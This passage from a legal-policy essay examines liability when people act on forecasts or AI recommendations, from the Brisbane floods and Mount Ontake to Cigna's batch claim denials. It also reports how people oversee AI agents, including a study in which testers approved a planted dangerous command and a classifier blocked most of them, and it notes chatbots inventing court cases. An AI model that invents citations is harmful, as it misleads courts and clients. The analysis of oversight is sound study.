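Brisbane would have had some flooding however well the engineers did their job. Modelling put the peak at the upstream gauge at around 5,800 cubic metres per second even with no releases from Wivenhoe, because other rivers join below the dam. The claimants' expert simulated how a competent engineer would have operated the gates with the information available at the time, and the lowest peak in these simulations was about 8,300. The appeal judges later observed that only owners whose property flooded because the river rose above that level could claim. These included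 the shop's owner, since the model showed that the shop would have stayed dry.

The but-for test was also hard to apply because there were four engineers. Each could argue that the others' mistakes would have flooded the shop anyway, or that his own were too small to have done so. The judge instead asked whether the breaches together were enough to cause the harm, and held each defendant responsible for all of it. This resembles Thompson's answer to the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. The appeal court kept this part of the reasoning. In its view, it was artificial to divide one continuous operation into shifts and look for the one that flooded a particular property.

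The employers were responsible for the whole harm, but the judge still had to divide the damages among them. According to *Court rules on apportionment and interest in Brisbane floods class action* (2020), a case note by the law firm Barry Nilsson, he considered how far each engineer had fallen below the standard of care, how much each had contributed to the damage, and their conduct as a whole.

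| Engineer | Employer | Share | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malone | Seqwater | 37.5% | Failed for a time to declare a flood event; number of shifts |
| Ayre | SunWater | 30% | Senior position; shifts worked; did not carry out a recommended strategy |
| Ruffini | State of Queensland | 20% | Number of shifts; how dire conditions were while he was on duty |
| Tibaldi | Seqwater | 12.5% | Timing of his first shift; his particular breaches |

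Seqwater therefore bore 50%, SunWater 30% and the state 20%. These figures are less precise than they look. The judge accepted that he was drawing broad conclusions, and he limited the differences between the shares because the engineers had worked together. None of the four engineers was a defendant. Their employers were liable under vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for harm that employees carelessly cause in the course of their work.

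Seqwater's half of the liability is the sum of its two engineers' shares, so owning the dams added nothing to it. That is a questionable way to measure a deployer's responsibility, because it counts only what the people on shift did and not the role of whoever designed the shifts. Seqwater also tried to make SunWater cover its liability under an indemnity clause in their contract, but failed because the contract excluded indirect and consequential loss.

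### Why Seqwater won on appeal

SunWater and the state settled. Seqwater appealed, and in September 2021 the New South Wales Court of Appeal cleared it. The court relied on section 36 of the same Act, which protects public authorities, although people sometimes describe the reversal as a victory for peer opinion. Under that section, an authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no authority with the same functions could properly consider it reasonable.

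Hearsay, the journal of the Queensland Bar, quotes the four levels of conduct that the court distinguished:

- the right course of action, even if someone might foreseeably suffer harm
- an error of judgment that was not unreasonable, though some people would have avoided it
- something a reasonable person taking proper precautions would not have done
- something so unreasonable that the court cannot imagine any such authority thinking it reasonable

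An ordinary defendant is liable at the third level, but a public authority is liable only at the fourth. The trial judge had thought section 36 did not apply, partly because Seqwater had produced no operational or strategic plan giving it the function of flood control. The appeal judges held that controlling floods was plainly one of its functions. In *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*, Crown Law, the state's own lawyers, welcomed the ruling as giving public authorities more scope to defend negligence claims.

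Seqwater won partly because of the lower standard and partly because the appeal judges read the manual differently from the trial judge. The manual told engineers to choose a strategy based on the predicted level of the lake. The trial judge took this to mean the level the lake would reach if they released no water, which gives a higher figure and requires them to switch sooner to protecting the city. The appeal judges thought the engineers should predict the actual level, allowing for releases. They treated the manual as a practical document for engineers, to be read less strictly than a statute. On their reading, the forecasts late on 7 January could have justified switching to a strategy that protected the city, but did not require a competent engineer to do so.

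The appeal court took a similar view of a decision on 10 January, when the engineers stopped opening the gates further for about five hours. A manager at Brisbane City Council had warned them that even 3,500 cubic metres per second would submerge more than 300 properties. The trial judge called the decision unreasonable, but the appeal judges could not rule out that another authority would also have listened to the council.

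They also gave weight to the engineers' agreement with one another. Barry Nilsson's *Water authority levels a dam good defence* (2021) reports that a consensus among four trained and experienced engineers pointed against their conduct being unreasonable to that degree. The trial judge had treated the same agreement as a common negligent approach. Agreement is good evidence when people reach it independently, but these engineers worked as a team, and Crown Law notes that Seqwater's engineers followed the strategy their senior colleague had set. Four reviewers who approve one AI system's output give even less assurance, because they all start from the same recommendation.

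The High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal in April 2022. According to Barry Nilsson, the ruling cost the claimants around A$440 million. The claimants kept their settlements with SunWater and the state, so those two employers paid for much the same conduct for which Seqwater paid nothing. The percentages are also uncertain as a precedent. According to Maurice Blackburn, the claimants' law firm, the appeal judges doubted whether Queensland's statute allowed apportionment at all, since it covers wrongdoers who cause damage "independently of each other". But they also found it hard to imagine Seqwater's share being less than half, because only Seqwater held the licence to release the water.

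### Mount Ontake and the alert that stayed at level 1

Mount Ontake, a volcano in central Japan, erupted on 27 September 2014 while hikers were on it. Fifty-eight people died and five were never found. The Japan Meteorological Agency had kept the mountain at alert level 1, the lowest. Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths* reports that 32 survivors and relatives of the dead sued the national and prefectural governments for 376 million yen.

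The agency's written criteria for raising the alert to level 2, a warning about the area around the crater, included 50 or more volcanic earthquakes in a day. The agency counted 52 on 10 September, and the daily count peaked at 85. A few low-frequency earthquakes followed, a possible sign of moving fluids. On 25 September, two days before the eruption, someone at the agency's weekly meeting pointed out measurements suggesting that the mountain might be swelling. The officials discussed this and kept the alert at level 1.

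In July 2022 a district court found that a warning agency had breached its duty of care by not considering the data sufficiently. The plaintiffs still lost, because the court thought local authorities would not have closed the area in time even if the agency had raised the alert.

In October 2024 the Tokyo High Court rejected the claim for a different reason, holding that the officials had not breached their duty. According to *国家賠償請求控訴事件*, the Ministry of Justice's digest of the ruling, keeping the alert at level 1 was unlawful only if the decision was markedly unreasonable given what volcanologists knew at the time. In the full judgment, published by Courts of Japan, the court relied heavily on a note beneath the criteria. According to the note, the criteria were a guide, and officials should make an overall judgment using other data as well. Reaching 50 earthquakes therefore did not oblige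 them to raise the alert. More than 50 had occurred in a day in 1988 and 1992 without an eruption, and 164 had occurred in one day before the 2007 eruption.

The judges also considered what outside experts had done. On 17 September the agency had emailed several of them to say that it did not plan to raise the alert unless the activity changed further, and none objected. One professor later testified to feeling uneasy about the email but not knowing enough to argue against it. The experts' silence is weak evidence that they agreed, but this testimony made it more plausible that volcanology at the time gave no clear answer.

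The district court had mentioned that the officials discussed the possible swelling for only 15 to 20 minutes. The High Court removed this passage and wrote that the length of a deliberation does not in itself make a decision unreasonable. The test is whether the officials gave proper weight to the right considerations and whether the resulting decision was markedly unreasonable. A duty officer who signed off in 20 seconds could make the same argument, but would find it difficult to show what they could have weighed in that time.

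After the eruption the agency deleted the note, so meeting any one criterion now leads to level 2. The plaintiffs saw the deletion as proof that the criteria had always worked this way. The court disagreed because the agency had based the change on what it learned from the eruption. Officials who ignored the 50-earthquake criterion today would find it much harder to claim they had discretion.

The plaintiffs sued Nagano Prefecture for failing to repair broken seismometers on the mountain. The court held that the prefecture owed the climbers no duty to maintain the seismometers. An American court had reached nearly the same result about the buoy on Georges Bank, but on different legal grounds.

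### Prosecutions in Chile, New Zealand and Spain

Prosecutors have mostly pursued the people who controlled warnings rather than those who made forecasts. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile on 27 February 2010, the navy's oceanographic service issued a tsunami warning and then cancelled it. Officials told the public there was no danger while waves were still reaching the coast. Prosecutors charged officials from the navy service and the national emergency office, along with a deputy interior minister, with negligent homicide. The criminal case ended without a verdict in 2016, when a court suspended it on conditions that included payments to victims' families. In civil cases, courts ordered the state to compensate some of the families.

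Whakaari, a volcanic island in New Zealand popular with tour groups, erupted on 9 December 2019 and killed 22 people. GNS Science, the state research institute that monitored it, had raised the alert level three weeks earlier. The workplace safety regulator prosecuted the institute, which pleaded guilty to not doing enough to share what it knew about the risk with the helicopter pilots it hired to fly its staff to the island. The conviction did not rest on any failure to predict the eruption. A judge fined the institute NZ$54,000 in 2024. In 2025 the High Court overturned the conviction of the company that owned the island, because the company had granted access without controlling what happened there.

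Floods killed more than 220 people in the Spanish province of Valencia on 29 October 2024. The national weather agency had issued a red warning, its highest level, that morning. The regional government sent an alert to mobile phones only at 20:11, when many people were already trapped. In March 2025 an investigating judge named two former regional officials as suspects in a negligent homicide inquiry: Salomé Pradas, the minister responsible for emergencies, and Emilio Argüeso, the regional secretary for emergencies. The judge considered the damage to property unavoidable, but not the deaths. She declined to treat the weather agency's staff as suspects, because warning the public was the regional government's job. The regional president, Carlos Mazón, announced his resignation in November 2025. At the end of that year the inquiry was still open and nobody had stood trial.

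### What liability followed

| Case | Who advised | Who decided | What went wrong | Outcome and ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brown*, US | Weather Service | Boat crews | Storm forecast too late; buoy data missing | No liability: government discretion |
| *Brandt*, US | The Weather Channel | People on the boat | No bad weather forecast | No liability: no duty to a viewer |
| Brisbane, Australia | Weather bureau; engineers' own modelling | Four dam engineers | Large releases came late | Liable at trial; Seqwater cleared on appeal under the public-authority standard |
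| Mount Ontake, Japan | Agency staff, with outside experts | The agency | Alert stayed at level 1 | No liability: first for lack of causation, then for lack of breach |
| Tsunami, Chile | Navy service | Emergency officials | Warning cancelled; public reassured | Criminal case ended without a verdict; state paid some civil claims |
| Whakaari, New Zealand | GNS Science | GNS Science, for its own staff flights | Pilots not told enough about the risk | Guilty plea and fine under workplace safety law |
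| Valencia, Spain | National weather agency | Regional government | Phone alert came late | Inquiry open at the end of 2025 |

No court in these seven cases imposed liability simply because a forecast was wrong, but this offers forecasters only limited reassurance. The two American courts stopped before deciding whether the forecaster had been careless, so their rulings cannot show that liability depends on carelessness. The cases are also few and all prominent, and a larger sample might look different.

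Authority to act creates a duty and is a good guide to who ends up in court, but it is a much poorer guide to who loses, because a court still has to find that the person used the authority badly. Claimants sued the employers of the engineers who controlled the dam, and the judge in Valencia focused on those who could send the alert. But the Japanese agency, which alone set the volcano's alert level, was not liable. Nor were the former executives of TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant. According to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, a lower court had ordered them to pay 13 trillion yen for not acting on an official earthquake assessment from 2002. The Tokyo High Court reversed this because it found they could not have foreseen a tsunami that large.

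False reassurance explains the surviving conviction at L'Aquila, the lighthouse case and much of the anger in Chile. The two American weather cases do not fit this pattern, because the fishermen and the television viewer both went to sea after hearing that the weather would be fine. The distinction drawn in *Brown* best explains the difference. A lit lighthouse, or a statement that there is no danger, encourages people to stop taking precautions in a way that an ordinary forecast does not. A flood agency that stays silent reassures nobody unless it has led residents to believe that silence means safety.

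Departure from a written procedure is the least reliable of the three. The trial judge in Brisbane found it persuasive, and it was central to the claim over Mount Ontake, but in both cases the appeal judges read the document as leaving room for professional judgment. Departure is strong evidence of breach only when the procedure's wording leaves little room for that judgment. Written procedures may be more useful for defending people than for proving breach, since complying with the Brisbane manual would have exempted the dams' owner from liability altogether.

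The standard of care predicted the results better than any of these. Seqwater and the Japanese agency won on appeal under rules that excuse a public body's ordinary mistakes, and *Brown* was decided under a rule that excuses even an abuse of discretion. A private hospital or company that deploys AI could not count on such rules, so these cases should give it little encouragement.

Claimants who get past that standard must also show that a better decision would have helped them in time. The Brisbane shop owner showed this with a detailed model of the river, but the hikers' families failed at first instance because closing the mountain would have taken too long. Claims against the Japanese government over Fukushima continue to fail for the same reason. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a court ordered TEPCO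 to pay. It did not order the state to pay, because there was a substantial possibility that the accident would have happened anyway.

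## Checking whether the sign-off was a real review

The officials who left Mount Ontake's alert level unchanged could show a court evidence of what they had considered, including a meeting, an email to outside experts and several sets of measurements. A person who approves an AI recommendation may have no such evidence. So before deciding whether that person was careless, a court or employer has to find out whether they reviewed the recommendation at all.

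Five questions help to settle this.

| Question | Records that answer it | Signs of a hollow sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Was there enough time? | Timestamps for each case; rosters; targets | Seconds per case; approval in batches |
| Could the reviewer see the underlying information? | Log of opened files; a copy of the screen | Files never opened; a screen showing only the recommendation |
| Was the reviewer competent to judge it? | Qualifications; training; results on cases with known answers | Work outside the reviewer's field; no explanation for the approval |
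| Could the reviewer say no? | Written powers; appraisals; what followed earlier rejections | Penalties for disagreeing or for being slow |
| Did the reviewer ever say no? | Override rate, the share of recommendations the reviewer rejects or changes | No rejections in thousands of cases; identical wording |

A reviewer who lacks time, information, competence or authority can stop a bad recommendation only by luck, and much of the responsibility shifts to whoever arranged the work that way. A reviewer who had all four but approved without looking has little excuse. A low override rate does not by itself show that the reviewer failed to check, because someone who properly checks a very accurate system will also reject almost nothing.

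The deployer holds nearly all of these records. If the flood agency does not log when its duty officer opened each recommendation and what the screen showed, the officer's approval may be the only evidence left.

### Who set the pace?

The flood agency's roster would prove that the agency caused the pace of 20 seconds per recommendation by filling the shift with other duties. If the roster had left that time free, the same pace would be evidence against the officer. The timestamp for the section that flooded matters more than the median, because an officer with a 20-second median might still spend five minutes on a doubtful case.

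Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. A system called PxDx compared each diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

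PxDx is far simpler than a modern AI model, but the doctors' approval served the same purpose as the duty officer's. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that reviewing every denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors, so by his account the speed was intended. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them.

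Cigna also measured the speed of doctors who handled more complicated requests, in which nurses rather than software made the recommendations. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a monthly dashboard that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, but Debby Day, a former Cigna reviewer, and others understood it as the maximum.

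The reporters multiplied each doctor's cases by the listed times and divided the result by the hours worked. This reproduced 87% of the scores on the dashboard. Cigna said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing and did not tie pay to how long doctors took. But Day's manager wrote in a 2019 email that the score was one factor in raises and bonuses. That email is better evidence of who set the pace than either side's later account because it was written at the time.

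### What the reviewer could see and understand

Former employees told ProPublica that doctors using PxDx saw no patient records. Without those records, a doctor can only confirm that the diagnosis and the procedure do not match, which the software has already determined.

One patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor then reviewed his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. A log of opened files would therefore prove that a reviewer had access to the information, but not that the reviewer understood it.

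Day's work shows how competence helps a reviewer catch errors. A nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of a patient's neck, and Day noticed that the injury was to the hip. In another case, she worked out that a patient whose file mentioned a sexually transmitted disease had toenail fungus. Catching either error required reading the file, and the second also required some medical knowledge. But a general qualification may not be enough. California requires whoever denies a request on medical grounds to be competent to evaluate "the specific clinical issues involved".

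A competent duty officer would know both the river and the system. For example, the officer should recognise when a rising gauge upstream contradicts a recommendation not to warn, and should know whether the system performs badly when snow is melting. Training records and practice on past floods could show whether the officer has this knowledge, but the officer cannot use it if the screen displays only the recommendation.

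### What happens to reviewers who disagree

A reviewer's formal authority to reject a recommendation is easy to prove but may mean little in practice. Day could approve or reject any request she reviewed. In October 2020 Cigna put her on a performance plan under which she had to raise her productivity score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. She said managers did not want to hear about the errors she was catching, and nobody would tell her how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions. Cigna called her a "disgruntled former employee" and said the plan was meant to help her meet basic standards. Much of the story rests on her word, but emails and a recorded phone call support her account of the pressure to work faster.

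Day was penalized for being slow rather than for disagreeing, but such a penalty can also discourage disagreement if disagreeing takes longer. Another former Cigna doctor said denying a request was far quicker than approving it, because the nurse had already written text justifying a denial. Staff reportedly called this "click and close". Cigna replied that it had never heard the term and that approving everything would be quickest.

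An investigator could check whether a duty officer had real authority to reject a recommendation by timing how long it takes to approve one and to reject one. If the officer can approve with one click but has to write a report and wake a supervisor to reject, the officer has less authority than the job description suggests.

### Interpreting the approval rate

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans of work that the agent presents.

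The gap suggests that people engage more with a plan, which they can read and judge as a whole, than with the latest in a long series of technical commands. Users may reject a good plan because they changed their minds, so we can't conclude that they catch 39% of bad plans. Most commands are probably safe, so the 97% figure doesn't prove that users are careless. That figure also leaves out many commands that users have chosen not to see. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files.

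An override rate means little without an estimate of how often the system is wrong. Suppose the duty officer works 200 shifts a year and so receives 24,000 recommendations. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the officer will see about 24 errors, and an officer who catches half of them will reject 12. A year without rejections would be strong evidence that nobody was really checking. If only one in 100,000 is wrong, the officer will probably see no errors all year, so a year without rejections would not show whether the officer was checking. The estimate has to come from something other than the approvals, such as comparing old recommendations with later river levels or planting errors.

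Identical wording is weaker evidence, because organisations have good reasons to use standard letters. It becomes more persuasive when the standard text does not fit the case.

### How often reviewers catch dangerous commands

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that contradicts it. Anthropic measured something close to this in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

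Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. A separate automated classifier that blocks risky actions stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and let through only six that testers rejected. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop could reflect differences between testers if the timing of the command wasn't random.

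The result is striking because the evidence was on the screen and the testers presumably knew how to read code. Inattention may explain it just as well as trust in the machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 13.6% may not apply elsewhere, because the testers were not working on their own projects, had nothing to lose, and each saw only one dangerous command. The comparison with the classifier also omits how often the testers and the classifier blocked harmless commands. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with the classifier. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

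A flood officer might be more alert than a paid tester because lives are at stake, or less alert because real floods are rare. But 70 of the officer's 120 approvals come after the fiftieth, where the testers did worst.

### Where the Cigna lawsuit stands

Patients who sued Cigna in California in July 2023 had insurance plans promising that a medical director, one of Cigna's reviewing doctors, would decide whether care was medically necessary. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's reading of that promise. He wrote that the promise could not mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

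The judge also considered the California law that allows only a competent health professional to deny a request on medical grounds. He reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each request cannot even oversee the algorithm. At this stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that the doctors worked that fast.

Cigna submitted a statement from one of its medical officers that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient. Three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter and offered no evidence to the contrary, so the judge dismissed their claims about PxDx. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied both that PxDx is an algorithm and that its decisions broke federal benefits law.

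A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed on 12 August removed another plaintiff, leaving two. They want to represent everyone in the same position, which requires the judge's permission. Later that month, the two sides proposed 29 October as the deadline for requesting that permission in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By the time they filed it, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

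The patients in the California case are suing two Cigna companies, not the doctors whose names appeared on the letters. The doctors have not become a moral crumple zone, partly because the lawsuit is about how Cigna organised the reviews.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect a person, such as refusing them credit. Companies could avoid this restriction if one calculated a score and another formally made the decision.

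The EU Court of Justice closed much of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract.

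The court relied on the German judges' description of what banks did. A score that was too low led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). In effect, this showed that banks rarely overrode a low score, and the court used it to identify who was really deciding. The court was also concerned that if only the bank counted as the decision-maker, applicants would lose their right to learn how an automated decision about them was made. The bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

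The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and it concerns data protection rather than compensation for negligence. It also doesn't cover the flood agency, whose system makes recommendations about stretches of river, not individuals. But its reasoning still applies to the agency. If the duty officer almost never departs from the system's recommendation, it is hard to argue that the officer is making the decision.

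### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

In the UK, whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision is now a statutory question. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with more permissive rules from 5 February 2026. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*, these rules apply when a system makes a decision about a person that has legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement. The parallel rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, also use the phrase "meaningful human involvement".

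The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. Organisations may now fully automate many more decisions, but they must tell people about those decisions and let them object, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

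An organisation escapes these duties if it can show that a person was meaningfully involved, so it has a reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do. The regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (ICO, 2026) mentions evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on 31 March.

Older, more concrete guidelines from European data protection authorities call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. These criteria cover three of the five questions but leave out time, which was the most obvious problem at Cigna.

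### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These requirements take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

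Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name. Providers must supply the system to deployers in a form that enables overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, particularly when it makes recommendations for a person to decide on. This is a modest safeguard, because a warning label might satisfy it, and an officer who knows about automation bias still has only 20 seconds to review a recommendation. The article sets no minimum review time and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

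In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding standard, judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They say this depends partly on working conditions, such as available time. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

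### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks the problem goes deeper than bad design. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. He also argued that requiring oversight does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use and lets agencies and developers shift responsibility to its operators. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review before using it.

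In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise the same policies on different grounds, without taking a position on whether a person or a machine should decide. They argue that lawmakers respond to worries about algorithms by adding a person without working out what that person is for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers assume that combining the two gives the strengths of both, but the combination creates problems of its own.

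Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles a person might have, including correcting errors, slowing a process down, protecting the dignity of the people affected and being accountable for the result. Someone well placed for one role can be useless in another. The flood agency may say that its officer is there to correct errors, but under the current roster the officer is equipped to do little more than take the blame. Crootof and colleagues use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate.

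Many of these failures come from conditions an organisation can change, which is the best reply to Green. Day caught errors when she took the time to read files, and Claude Code's users often push back when they have a whole plan to consider. Gaube and colleagues add that checking individual outputs is only one layer of oversight. Other people can look for patterns across thousands of cases and have the system retrained or the work reorganised, which a reviewer looking at one case cannot do.

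This reply does not justify a rule that merely requires a sign-off, and Gaube and colleagues accept that people may sometimes be unable to provide oversight. Both they and Green would judge oversight by evidence that it works, so they disagree less than it first appears. Green's view that the agency should have to produce that evidence is more persuasive, because the agency chose the system, wrote the roster and keeps the logs, whereas the officer could prove very little.

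The flood agency could also be more honest about its officer's role. The officer could spend the 40 minutes reviewing ten recommendations for four minutes each, instead of all 120. The agency would then have to admit that the system alone was deciding the other 110, and take responsibility for those decisions itself.

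## Judging the reviewer by professional standards

Timestamps and logs can show what a reviewer did before approving a recommendation. To judge whether that was enough, a court or employer also has to know what the reviewer should have done. Licensed professions already have written standards that cover much of this, because members who sign a document are vouching for the work behind it.

A disciplinary body compares the signer's conduct with that promise. It need not find any harm, so its rulings can focus on the check itself. The flood agency's duty officer may not belong to a licensed profession, but a court deciding what a careful officer would have done could look at what other professions expect of their members.

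### What an engineer's seal means

In the United States, licensed engineers put their seal on drawings and reports they take responsibility for. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids them to sign documents on subjects they are not competent in, or documents "not prepared under their direction and control". The society also expects them to keep "responsible charge", which means being actively involved from conception to completion. Reviewing drawings that someone else has finished does not meet this definition.

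The society's ethics board applied these rules to AI in Case 24-2, NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer, whose retired mentor could no longer check her work, used AI to draft a report on a contaminant and preliminary plans for groundwater infrastructure. She checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features required by local regulations.

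The board did not object to her using AI for either task. It approved of how she had checked the report but faulted her for uploading the client's private information without permission and leaving out technical citations. It found that sealing the plans was unethical because she had not kept responsible charge of them. The board compared using AI to supervising an intern and said the engineer should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the result before accepting it.

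If reviewing finished work is never enough, the careful review alone cannot explain why the report was acceptable. The best explanation is that the engineer had also observed the site for over a year, supplied the information and steered the draft. The duty officer plays no comparable part in producing a flood recommendation, and so would fail the definition even with four minutes to review each one.

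The board's opinions are advisory, and state licensing boards decide who may practise. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI software as a tool that its rules do not directly ban. Licensing boards can severely punish engineers who seal work without adequate review. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel, killing 114 people. Missouri's board revoked the licences of the project engineer and of the superior who had sealed the drawings, and a state appeals court upheld this in 1988. The engineers had argued that, by custom, the steel fabricator designed the connection that failed, but the court did not let them pass on the responsibility that came with the seal.

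### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have issued many more rulings about lawyers who didn't check AI output, because chatbots invent court cases and opposing lawyers try to look them up. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises that how much lawyers need to check depends on the AI tool and the task, but that they remain responsible for the work.

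The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. As the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025) recounts, the New York court could not find seven of the cases cited and ordered the lawyer to produce them. He asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases instead of trying to find them. A colleague had signed the filing without reading them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly.

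Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such inventions. It had about 712 entries by the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). These figures don't measure how many lawyers were careless, because they include people who represented themselves and leave out inventions that nobody noticed. In a sample of 114 cases involving lawyers, Stanford CIS found that the firms were overwhelmingly solo or small practices, where a lawyer may have no colleague to do a second check.

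Penalties for fake citations vary widely. In February 2026 a federal judge in Kansas noted earlier penalties ranging from $500 to $31,000. The following month an appeals court ordered two Tennessee lawyers to pay $15,000 each, plus their opponents' legal fees and double costs, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). The ABA Journal reports that a lawyer in an Oregon case had to pay $80,000 in attorney fees and about $15,000 in fines. He had tried to hide the invented material by deleting it and refiling his argument. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000. Ending a case can punish a client who had no way of checking the citations.

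In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.*, the Sixth Circuit's punishment of the Tennessee lawyers did not depend on proof that they had used AI. The court said a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, wherever it came from. It distinguished failing to check citations from ordinary untidiness, and did not count typos or sloppy citations.

The English court took a similar approach in *Ayinde*, which dealt with two cases together. In one, a trainee barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. She denied using AI to prepare it. The judges thought she had either included the fakes deliberately or used AI and was lying about it, and that either would be contempt of court. They referred her to her regulator rather than start contempt proceedings, partly because such proceedings could not address possible failings by the people who had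 trained and supervised her.

In the other case, a solicitor had relied on legal research done by his client, who had used AI. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one invented decision was attributed to the judge who was reading it. The judges took this as a sign that the solicitor had not meant to deceive anyone, but they still referred him to his regulator. They wrote that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else who has, must check the results against authoritative sources, just as they must when they rely on a trainee's work.

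These cases set a demanding standard for the duty officer, because a lawyer's check is unusually easy. Whether a cited case exists is a yes-or-no question, and anyone can search for the case in the National Archives' database of English judgments. Lawyers can also often get more time, which a duty officer can't do when a river is rising. In the Kansas case, the lawyer who used ChatGPT was caring for dying relatives, and the judge was sympathetic but pointed out that the lawyer could have asked for an extension.

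### What happened to lawyers who signed without reading

The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' ruling in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026) is the most useful for deciding what a signature means when several people sign. Five lawyers signed two briefs in a patent dispute. One of them had used ChatGPT without checking any of its output or telling the others.

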